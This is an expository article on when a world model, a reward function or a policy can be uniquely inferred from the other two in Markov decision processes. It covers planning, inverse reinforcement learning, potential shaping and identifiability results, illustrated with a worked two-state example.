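# Inferring a world model, a goal or a policy from the other two: when the answer is unique

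## World models, goals, policies and what it means to identify one

In decision theory, three things describe an agent. Its world model gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Its goal assigns a number to how good each outcome is. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and is the part an observer can see. A policy makes sense only as a way of pursuing some goal in some world, so one can try to infer any one of the three from the other two.

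Whether we can infer a person's goal from their behavior can depend on what we know about their beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect strong sun and want to avoid sunburn. We can make a decent guess at his aim if we know which forecast he heard. Without that, watching him carry the umbrella on fifty more dry mornings won't tell us which explanation is right.

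Economists and computer scientists came to this problem separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices over time, mostly to predict how they would respond to an untried change, such as a much lower car tax in Denmark. Machine learning researchers usually want to infer goals that are hard to write down but easy to demonstrate. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

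### The decision process

Both fields work with the Markov decision process, which has $S$ states and $A$ actions available in each. At each time step, the agent sees the current state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The world then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The transition function $P$ serves as the world model, and the reward function $r$ serves as the goal. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

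A world with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, *a* and *b*, is enough to try all of this out. The discount factor γ is 0.8. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) has an example with the same states, actions and discount factor. The rest of the specification fits in a table.

| State | Action | Chance of moving to state 0 | Chance of moving to state 1 | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
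| 0 | *a* | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0 | *b* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | *a* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | *b* | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The agent gets a reward only when it takes *a* in state 0. But *a* also makes it leave state 0 seven times in ten, whereas *b* gives no reward but usually keeps it there.

A policy π gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy forever:

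$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s \,\big]$$

The Q-value is the same quantity for an agent that takes some particular action first and goes over to the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Averaging the Q-values over the policy's own choices gives back the value, $V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. So the two definitions together form a set of linear equations, one per state, and these equations have exactly one solution. The advantage of an action is what the agent gains by taking it once before returning to the policy, compared with following the policy straight away:

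$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

In the two-state world, the values of the policy "always *a*" satisfy V(0) = 1 + 0.8 × (0.30 V(0) + 0.70 V(1)) and V(1) = 0.8 × (0.40 V(0) + 0.60 V(1)), which gives V(0) ≈ 2.41 and V(1) ≈ 1.48. Taking *b* for a single step and then returning to *a* has a Q-value of about 1.74 in state 0, an advantage of −0.67, and about 1.68 in state 1, an advantage of +0.20. An agent that always takes *a* could therefore do better by taking *b* in state 1.

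Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone, and others let it depend on the next state too, as $r(s,a,s')$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging $r(s,a,s')$ over the next state always gives an $r(s,a)$ with the same values. But the averaging uses $P$, so the two rewards are interchangeable only while the transition function stays the same.

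### Optimal and softmax policies

An optimal policy always takes a best action. To say which actions are best, define the optimal value of each state by the equation

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \right]$$

The bracketed expression is the optimal Q-value, $Q^{*}(s,a)$, and a best action is one that maximises it. $V^{*}$ and $Q^{*}$ are unique, but there can be more than one optimal policy because two actions can tie. We can also test whether a policy is optimal using only its own values. It is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage over it. "Always *a*" fails this test in state 1.

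Real agents make mistakes, and people facing the same situation twice often choose differently. A softmax policy allows for that. It takes every action with some probability, and prefers the better ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

The number β > 0 sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher Q-values. If one action's Q-value exceeds another's by 1, the agent is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to take it. A very large β brings the policy close to an optimal one, and a β near zero makes the choice close to uniformly random.

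Which Q-value goes into the formula? Two answers are in common use. Putting in $Q^{*}$ gives what researchers call the Boltzmann-rational policy. This describes an agent that errs now but evaluates its options as though it would act perfectly from the next step on. The alternative is a "soft" Q-value, which replaces the maximum over next actions with a smoothed version of it:

$$Q_{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\mathrm{soft}}(s',a')\big)$$

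The result is the policy that maximises discounted reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Skalse and Abate motivate this policy with a choice between trains. A route with several connections may be slightly faster if nothing goes wrong, but someone who knows they might miss a connection has reason to take the direct train.

Rawat and Rust explain that the soft version was derived differently in economics. In economists' models, each person always takes the strictly best action, but each action's payoff includes a private shock that the researcher can't observe. If the shocks follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the researcher sees choices that exactly match a softmax over soft Q-values. The same formula can therefore describe an agent that randomises or one that always takes its best action.

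To reason backwards from a policy, an observer must assume something about how the agent turns its goal and world model into actions. This assumption is called a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate treat optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-Q behaviour as the three standard models, since most existing algorithms assume one of them. They also think all three describe people inaccurately, and that nobody will ever fully correct this.

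### Three inferences

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) draws the possible inferences as a triangle with the world model, the goal and the policy at its corners, where any two are used to infer the third.

| Inference | Inputs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
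| Recovery of the world model | Goal and policy | World model |

Planning is the forward direction and by far the oldest of the three. Route planners do it, as do chess engines that search ahead. Stuart Russell posed inverse reinforcement learning as a problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it its first formal treatment in 2000. Psychologists call a closely related problem inverse planning. Recovering the world model is the newest of the three problems. Richens and colleagues write in a conference poster that it "completes a conceptual triad" with the other two.

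The triangle slightly simplifies the mathematics. Richens and colleagues study agents that have no reward function or discount factor. Each goal is an instruction in a formal language for statements about time, such as "reach this state eventually, and after that take this action", and the agent tries to maximise the probability of carrying it out. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The policy is also goal-conditioned, meaning it takes the goal as an input, so an observer can give the same agent one goal after another and see what it does. Batra keeps rewards and asks what an observer could learn from seeing only the best actions under every possible reward. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer can also see the agent's Q-values.

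"World model" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either the true transition function or the agent's subjective world model, which is the transition function the agent acts as if it believed. Predicting what a particular agent will do requires planning with its subjective model, since planning with the true one shows what a well-informed agent would do. Much of the work on inferring goals assumes that the two models are the same, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Richens and colleagues try to infer the true transition function. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred a subjective one, namely what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. This was feasible because a tennis player's goal is not seriously in doubt.

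### What it means to identify something

All three inferences raise the question of whether there is only one answer. Econometricians have the most careful vocabulary for this, and *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) sorts out more than two dozen of their terms. The basic method is to suppose one has unlimited data of the kind being collected, work out everything the data would reveal, and then find which values of the unknown quantity could have produced it. For someone watching an agent in every state, unlimited data would reveal the agent's exact policy.

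Two candidates are observationally equivalent if they would produce the same observations, and a candidate's equivalence class is the set of all candidates equivalent to it. Suppose the reward is unknown, and let $f(r)$ be the policy that an agent with reward $r$ would follow under a fixed world model, discount factor and behavioural model. Then $r_1$ and $r_2$ belong to the same class exactly when $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$. The reward is identifiable if every class has a single member. It is partially identifiable if the observations rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

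For instance, adding 5 to all four rewards in the two-state world raises every value by 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 under any policy. The differences in value between actions stay the same, so an optimal agent and both kinds of softmax agent behave as before. (This is the simplest case of potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same.) Doubling the rewards also preserves the optimal policy, but it changes a softmax policy because it doubles all the gaps between Q-values. Whether an observer can tell $r$ from $2r$ therefore depends on the behavioural model and on whether β is known, since a softmax agent with doubled rewards and half the β behaves exactly like the original.

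More data of the same kind would not remove these ambiguities. Suppose a softmax agent in state 1 takes *b* with probability 0.6. An observer who estimates that probability from 100 visits will typically be off by about 0.05, and one with 10,000 visits by about 0.005. This estimation error shrinks with more visits, but no number of visits will show whether someone added 5 to all the rewards, because the agent behaves the same either way. A better algorithm would not help either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure "a fact about the model". An extra assumption can help, as can data of another kind, such as observations of the same agent in a different environment.

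*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), a paper on causal inference, notes that an identifiable quantity may still be very hard to estimate, and that a guess may be close to the truth even though nobody has shown that the data determine the answer uniquely. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tries to estimate the entire set of rewards compatible with the agent's behaviour rather than the one true reward. An exact policy determines that set, though not the true reward, so it makes sense to ask how many demonstrations would be enough to estimate the set.

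*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging an equivalence class of rewards by what the observer wants the answer for. If every reward in the class leads to the same result in that use, any of them will do, however large the class is.

### Counting unknowns

There is a quick way to see that a policy can't pin down everything behind it. The reward function consists of SA numbers. The transition function has a row of S probabilities for each of the SA pairs of state and action, and since each row must sum to one, S − 1 of them are free. That makes SA(S − 1) numbers for the transitions. Add one for the discount factor, and the total comes to

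$$SA + SA(S-1) + 1 = S^2A + 1$$

A policy has A − 1 free probabilities in each state, or S(A − 1) altogether. With 10 states and 4 actions, 401 unknown numbers stand behind 30 observable ones. A softmax policy varies continuously with the numbers behind it, and no continuous map from 401 dimensions into 30 can be one-to-one, so many different combinations must produce the same behaviour. (Rawat and Rust get 431 by counting a little differently: their formula has S(A − 1) rewards and all S²A transition probabilities. They also describe the situation as "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

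If the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor, there are 40 unknown rewards and 30 observed probabilities, a shortfall of 10, or one per state. If the observer knows the reward and the discount factor instead, there are 360 unknown transition probabilities and the same 30 observed ones. By this count, finding the world model from a single policy looks much harder than finding the goal, which is a reason to watch the agent pursue several goals. Twelve goals, with 30 observed probabilities each, would match the 360 unknowns. But equal counts don't guarantee a unique answer, because what the observer sees under the twelfth goal may already follow from what they saw under the other eleven.

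Identification is even harder than the count suggests when the agent always takes the best action, because the observer sees only one choice in each state and no probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ such policies, a little over a million, but a continuum of possible rewards. In the two-state world, nine numbers determine the behaviour, but an agent that never faces a tie between actions can behave in only four ways.

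## Deriving the policy from a world model and a goal

Planning is the closest of the three inferences to a well-posed problem. A well-posed problem has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the inputs change it only slightly. The optimal values of a finite, discounted decision process meet all three conditions. The optimal policy can fail the last two, because two actions can tie, and near a tie a tiny change in the inputs can change which action is best.

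### Why the optimal values are unique

The Bellman operator $T$, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns any guess $V$ at the values of the states into a new guess, $TV$. In each state, an action's score is its reward plus γ times the average of $V$ over the possible next states, and the new guess for that state is the highest score.

The optimal value function is a guess that $T$ leaves unchanged. To see why there can't be two of them, take any two guesses $V$ and $W$, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them in any state. Score one action in one state under both guesses. The reward is the same in both scores, so it cancels. What remains is γ times the difference between two averages over the next state, and since $V$ and $W$ never differ by more than $d$, neither do their averages. Each action's two scores are therefore at most $\gamma d$ apart. The same goes for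 the best scores, because the maxima of two lists can't differ by more than the lists do at some entry. So

$$\max_s \big|(TV)(s) - (TW)(s)\big| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s \big|V(s) - W(s)\big|$$

A map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor is a contraction. If $T$ left both $V$ and $W$ unchanged, then $d \le \gamma d$, which forces $d = 0$. And an unchanged guess does exist, because each application of $T$ changes the guess by at most γ times as much as the last one did, so the guesses converge. (Rawat and Rust state the result for Euclidean distance, where it can fail. If every action led to state 0 and γ were 0.8, the guesses (1, 0) and (0, 0) would start 1 apart and end up 1.13 apart.)

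A policy that takes a maximising action in every state has value $V^{*}$, since $V^{*}$ solves that policy's value equations. No policy has a higher value, even one that uses the whole history.

### Solving the two-state world

Value iteration is an algorithm that applies $T$ repeatedly. Starting from a guess of zero, it gives the following values for the two-state world.

| Round | Value of state 0 | Value of state 1 |
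| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.07 |
| Limit | 2.84 | 2.07 |

The best actions are *a* in state 0 and *b* in state 1. Looking one step ahead from the round 1 guesses already identifies them, although the values take about twenty rounds to come within 0.04 of their limits.

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, gets there faster. It solves for the values of some policy, switches to any action with a positive advantage, and repeats. Starting from "always *a*", it switches to *b* in state 1, and the equations become

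$$V(0) = 1 + 0.8\,[\,0.30\,V(0) + 0.70\,V(1)\,], \qquad V(1) = 0.8\,[\,0.67\,V(0) + 0.33\,V(1)\,]$$

and the solution is 2.84 and 2.07. Now *b* is worse than *a* by 0.72 in state 0, and *a* is worse than *b* by 0.17 in state 1, so no further switch helps. Neither action pays anything in state 1, but *b* is more likely to take the agent back to where the reward is.

### Ties, and how entropy removes them

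Suppose we now subtract 0.2 from the reward for taking *b* in state 1. Both actions there have a Q-value of exactly 1.48, so the agent does equally well by taking *a*, taking *b*, or choosing between them at random with any probabilities. Planning then returns every policy that, in each state, chooses only among the best actions. All of these policies have the same values.

Ties are rare in the sense that almost any small change to the rewards breaks them. A charge of 0.19 or 0.21 would leave one best action. But ties are common in practice because people tend to write simple goals. If the goal is a corner two blocks north and two blocks east, six routes tie for shortest.

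An entropy bonus removes ties completely. In each state the agent now picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\, Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_a q_a \log q_a$$

If two different sets of probabilities were both optimal, their average would have the average of their expected Q-values but more than the average of their entropies, so it would score higher than either. The optimal probabilities are therefore unique. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives the softmax policy, as Kang (2026) derives for β = 1 in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. The value this policy achieves is the smoothed maximum in the soft Q-value. The contraction argument still holds when this smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one, so the soft Q-values are also unique.

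In the original two-state world, with β = 5, the softmax policy takes *a* in state 0 about 98% of the time and *b* in state 1 about 68% of the time, so the agent gives up some reward for randomness. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that in finite problems, as β grows without limit, the policy converges to a single optimal policy, the one with the most discounted entropy over the whole future. This policy may not split evenly between tied actions. In the tied version of the example, the limit is about 53% *a* and 47% *b*, because *a* more often leaves the agent in state 1, where it can still randomise. To get an even split, Jhaveri and colleagues compute the Q-values with a much smaller entropy bonus than the one they use to choose actions, and then shrink both.

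### How errors carry into the plan

Planners usually work with estimated values. Say an estimate is within ε of $V^{*}$ in every state, and the agent takes whichever action looks best one step ahead. The estimate can flatter the chosen action by at most γε and undersell the best one by at most γε, so a single choice costs at most 2γε. The agent may make a mistake like this at every step, and the worst-case loss $L$ therefore satisfies $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, or

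$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Singh and Yee prove this bound in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. It is 8ε when γ = 0.8 and 198ε when γ = 0.99. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent cares about, is 5 in the first case and 100 in the second.

The planner can't measure ε without knowing $V^{*}$, but it can apply $T$ once more and measure how much the guess changes. If the largest change is δ, the contraction property guarantees that the guess was within δ/(1 − γ) of $V^{*}$. In the table above, the largest change from round 3 to round 4 is about 0.26, so the round 3 values are off by at most 1.32, and the actual error is 1.26.

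The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. In state 1 of the example, *b* looks better whenever the estimated value of state 0 exceeds that of state 1. The true values are 0.77 apart, so errors of up to 0.38 in each leave the plan unchanged. Slightly larger errors can switch the agent to *a* in state 1, which loses 0.59 if it starts there, while the bound allows a loss of about 3.1.

Errors in the world model do more damage, because they affect every step of the prediction. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the planner knows them, and that in each state its model puts at most a fraction η of the probability on the wrong next states. The classic simulation lemma says that the predicted value of any fixed policy is then off by at most γη/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts the same misplaced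 probability more than once, and prove a bound that no one can improve:

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\eta)}$$

Their worst case is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but which the faulty model assigns a small probability of moving to a state with no reward. A plan made in the wrong model can lose twice the resulting error in value, since the model may overestimate the chosen plan and underestimate the best one. The figures below are for η equal to one percentage point.

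| γ | Largest possible value | Classic bound on the prediction error | Tight bound | Bound on the plan's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

So at γ = 0.99, if the model is wrong by one percentage point, there is almost no guarantee about the plan. These are worst cases, though, and a model can have large errors that don't change the plan.

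### When the inputs don't determine an answer

The uniqueness argument requires γ below 1. Without discounting, an agent in the two-state world collects infinite total reward under both "always *a*" and the better policy, so total reward can't rank them. Average reward per step can, because it is 0.36 for "always *a*" and 0.49 for the better policy. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that a policy with the best average always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. Suppose a prize is worth 1 − 1/n if the agent claims it on day n. The prize grows every day, so waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent should claim the prize on day 3.

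Discounting doesn't guarantee an optimal policy if infinitely many actions are available at once. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) has an example in which the agent chooses among numbered gambles, where gamble n pays n with some probability and 1 otherwise. If the chance of winning is 1/n, the average payoff is 2 − 1/n, so gamble n + 1 is always better than gamble n.

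An undiscounted Bellman equation can also have too many solutions. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), an agent in one of two states gets a reward of 0 for staying or −1 for moving to the other. The true value of both states is 0, but any two values no more than 1 apart solve the equation. A planner that used the values 0 and 1 would rate moving from the first state to the second as highly as staying. The instructions that Richens and colleagues use as goals can have the same problem, since they have no discount factor. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) deals with it by setting the value to zero wherever the agent is permanently stuck and can never satisfy the instruction.

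Sometimes the goal is incomplete. "Reach the engineer" doesn't cover what to do afterwards, so all actions are equally good from then on. A missing entry in a reward function is worse, because the best action may depend on the missing value. If the reward for *b* in state 1 were missing, *b* would be the best action there for any value above −0.2 and *a* for any value below it.

### When the answer is unique but out of reach

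Finite planning is tractable if the states can be listed. The optimal values solve a linear program that minimises the sum of the $V(s)$ while keeping each $V(s)$ at least as large as every action's one-step score. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves any linear program in a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the program's size, however many digits its numbers have (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). For planning, the number of steps is therefore polynomial in the number of states and actions, whatever the discount factor. Earlier guarantees of this kind needed a fixed discount factor.

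The trouble is the number of states. Twenty variables with ten values each make 10²⁰ of them. If the variables are continuous, the planner has to approximate, and Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, prove a limit on how cheaply any algorithm can do so. They let the algorithm look up the reward and the transition density at any points it likes, and assume that both vary smoothly. With n state variables and m action variables, computing the values to within ε can take a number of lookups of at least the order of

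$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}$$

With three state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 7, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 128, and raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by 16,384.

An algorithm that makes too few lookups leaves much of the space unexamined. Chow and Tsitsiklis construct a second problem by shifting probability within the unexamined regions, so that it agrees with the original at every point the algorithm checked but has optimal values more than 2ε away. The algorithm gives the same output for both problems, so it must be wrong about at least one. Each problem has exactly one optimal value function, but the algorithm's lookups are too few to distinguish the two problems. The theorem covers only values. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, withdrew a short argument that extended it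 to near-optimal policies, though they still thought the claim was probably true.

A planner can avoid listing all the states by simulating forward from the current one. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a result that such planners need at least on the order of $2^H$ simulator calls in the worst case to look $H$ steps ahead. For 30 steps, that is about a billion calls.

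Planning is harder still when the agent sees only a noisy signal of the state, because it has to plan from its entire history of signals. With discounting, the best achievable value is still a single number. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value, according to a 1999 result that *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) makes the same claim about finding near-optimal solutions to discounted problems, but this can't be right if "near-optimal" means within a fixed margin. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.8, everything after step 40 is worth less than 0.001 in total, so a planner could ignore it and search the finite problem that remains. Even with two possible signals per step, that means planning for about a trillion histories. Real agents take shortcuts,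 and an observer who doesn't know which ones will find it harder to infer their goals.

### Many inputs, one plan

Even perfect planning loses most of the information in the goal and the world model. In the two-state world, the reward for *b* in state 1 could be any number above −0.2, and the optimal policy would still be *a* in state 0 and *b* in state 1. The policy would also stay the same if we kept the original rewards and set *b*'s chance of returning to state 0 anywhere above 0.40. Someone who sees this policy can't recover either number, even if they know everything else about the agent and its world. A softmax agent's policy contains more information, because its probabilities shift with both numbers, but still too little to determine every unknown. Since many goals and many world models lead to the same policy, we generally can't infer a unique goal or world model from a policy.

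## Inferring the goal when the world model is known

Even if an observer knows the transition function and the discount factor, and has watched an agent long enough to know its policy exactly, many rewards will fit. How many depends on the behavioural model. If the agent always takes a best action, its choices give inequalities that the reward must satisfy. A softmax agent's choices give equations, because the observer can also see how often it takes the worse actions.

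### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper derives the inequalities for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ be the vector of state rewards, $P_\pi$ the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ the same matrix when it takes action $a$ in every state. The policy's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage over it. Taking a different action for one step doesn't change the current reward, which depends only on the state, so it can only change where the agent goes next. The next state must therefore be worth at least as much, on average, under the policy's own action as under any other:

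$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a$$

This is one inequality per state for each action.

If $R$ is zero, the left side is zero, so the zero reward passes the test for every policy. Any constant reward also passes, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does can't do better by changing its behaviour. Adding two solutions together, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another solution. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, while keeping the rewards small. This produces a single answer, but nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that it is the right one.

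In the two-state world, *b* is more likely than *a* to lead to state 0 from either state. If an agent always takes *b*, both inequalities therefore reduce to R(0) ≥ R(1), so we learn only that the agent doesn't prefer state 1.

The optimal policy from the previous section takes *a* in state 0 and *b* in state 1, which are the actions more likely to move the agent to the other state. The inequality for state 0 requires V(1) ≥ V(0), and the one for state 1 requires V(0) ≥ V(1). The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only if R(0) = R(1). So an observer who assumed that the reward depends only on the state would conclude that this agent doesn't care about anything. The true reward isn't among the solutions because it depends on the action.

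If we allow rewards that depend on the action, the same reasoning gives two conditions on the four rewards:

$$r(0,a) - r(0,b) \ge \tfrac{5}{18}\Delta, \qquad r(1,a) - r(1,b) \le \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(0,a) - r(1,b)$$

The true rewards (1 for *a* in state 0 and zero for everything else) satisfy these conditions by 0.72 in state 0 and 0.17 in state 1, which are also the margins by which the best action in each state beats the other. But the two inequalities only weakly constrain the four rewards.

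### Potential shaping

Some rewards satisfy the conditions with exactly the same margins as the true one. Ng, Harada and Russell described the main family of them in 1999. Give each state a number $h(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Along any path, the discounted extra reward over the first $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\, h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0)$$

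Every potential in between cancels, because the agent gains $\gamma h(s')$ for moving to $s'$ and loses $h(s')$ one step later, and discounting makes these two amounts equal. As $T$ grows, the first term on the right vanishes and leaves $-h(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. So for every policy, shaping lowers the value of state $s$ and the Q-values of all actions in $s$ by $h(s)$, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

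Averaging over next states gives the shaped $r'(s,a)$. With $h$ = (0, 5), the two-state world becomes:

| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original optimal Q-value | Shaped optimal Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *a* | 1 | 3.80 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 0 | *b* | 0 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 1 | *a* | 0 | −2.60 | 1.90 | −3.10 |
| 1 | *b* | 0 | −3.68 | 2.07 | −2.93 |

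The agent now seems to dislike state 1, where both actions have negative rewards, and it even takes *b*, the action with the lower reward. But when later rewards are counted, *b* is still better than *a* there by 0.17, and *a* is still the best action in state 0, by 0.72.

For example, an agent that moves from state 0 to state 1, stays there for one step and then returns to state 0 receives extra rewards of +4, −1 and −5. After discounting, these are 4, −0.8 and −3.2, which add up to zero.

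Shaping doesn't affect softmax agents either. For a Boltzmann-rational agent this is immediate, since all the optimal Q-values in a state move together. Kang proves it for soft Q-values. If every Q-value in the next state falls by $h(s')$, then the smoothed maximum there also falls by exactly $h(s')$, so the cancellation works as before. (Adding 5 to every reward, the example from the first section, is shaping with $h$ = −25 in both states.)

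### Moving reward between next states

If the reward also depends on the next state, it can change in another way that no observer of the policy can detect. In state 0, action *a* has an expected reward of 1 and keeps the agent in state 0 with probability 0.30. The agent might get 8 when it stays and −2 when it leaves, or −6 when it stays and 4 when it leaves. The average is 1 in both cases, so every policy has the same value under both rewards, and the agent behaves the same way whether staying is rewarded or penalized.

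Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards differ by redistribution if they have the same expected value for every state and action:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r_2(s,a,s')$$

A transition with probability zero contributes nothing to either sum, so its reward can be any number. For example, if a robot can't pass through walls, its behaviour gives no information about its reward for doing so. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the reward is written as $r(s,a)$, because that is already an average over the next state. It does matter if we want to learn which outcomes the agent prefers.

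A third change is to multiply the reward by a positive number. As the first section showed, this change can be detected from the policy of a softmax agent with a known β, but not from an optimal policy.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which rewards remain possible under each of the three standard behavioural models. For both Boltzmann-rational policies (Theorem 45) and soft-Q policies (Theorem 46), two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states, or both. Both theorems hold for every transition function and discount factor.

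The proof for soft Q-values is short if we write the reward as $r(s,a)$. Let $V(s)$ be the smoothed maximum of the soft Q-values in state $s$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and substituting this into the definition of the soft Q-value gives

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

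The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. If two rewards produce the same policy, they share the logarithm, so the difference between them consists only of the terms in $V$, and those have exactly the form of potential shaping. Conversely, any choice of $V$ gives a reward that fits the policy. (Setting $V$ to zero leaves a multiple of log π, a reward that becomes important when the agent's beliefs are unknown too.)

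This agrees with the count in the first section, which left one number per state undetermined. Shaping accounts for all of these because it has one free number per state. If the reward also depends on the next state, the example with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards instead of 40, and redistribution accounts for the extra 360.

Optimal policies reveal far less. Assume that an agent facing a tie takes each of the tied actions at least some of the time, so that the observer learns the full set of best actions in every state. Theorem 47 then states that a reward $r_2$ fits if and only if there is some function ψ of the state with

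$$r_2(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \psi(s') \;\le\; \psi(s)$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $a$ is one of the observed best actions. The function ψ turns out to be the optimal value function for $r_2$. This gives a recipe for constructing every reward that fits. Pick any ψ you like, set the rewards of the observed actions to make the two sides equal, and give every other action any smaller reward. In the two-state world, ψ = 0 gives a reward of zero for *a* in state 0 and *b* in state 1, and any negative numbers for the other two actions. So an agent that wants nothing except to avoid two penalties is compatible with the behaviour. For a softmax agent, the rewards that fit form a two-dimensional family inside the four-dimensional space of all rewards. For an optimal agent, they fill a four-dimensional region.

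The assumption about ties also rules out the zero reward. Under the zero reward all actions tie, so the agent would sometimes take each of them, and an observer who sees it take only one action in some state can reject that reward. If the agent may break ties in any way, the observer can't rule out the zero reward. Skalse and Abate show that in that case an observer can't always find a reward with the right set of optimal policies, even with unlimited data.

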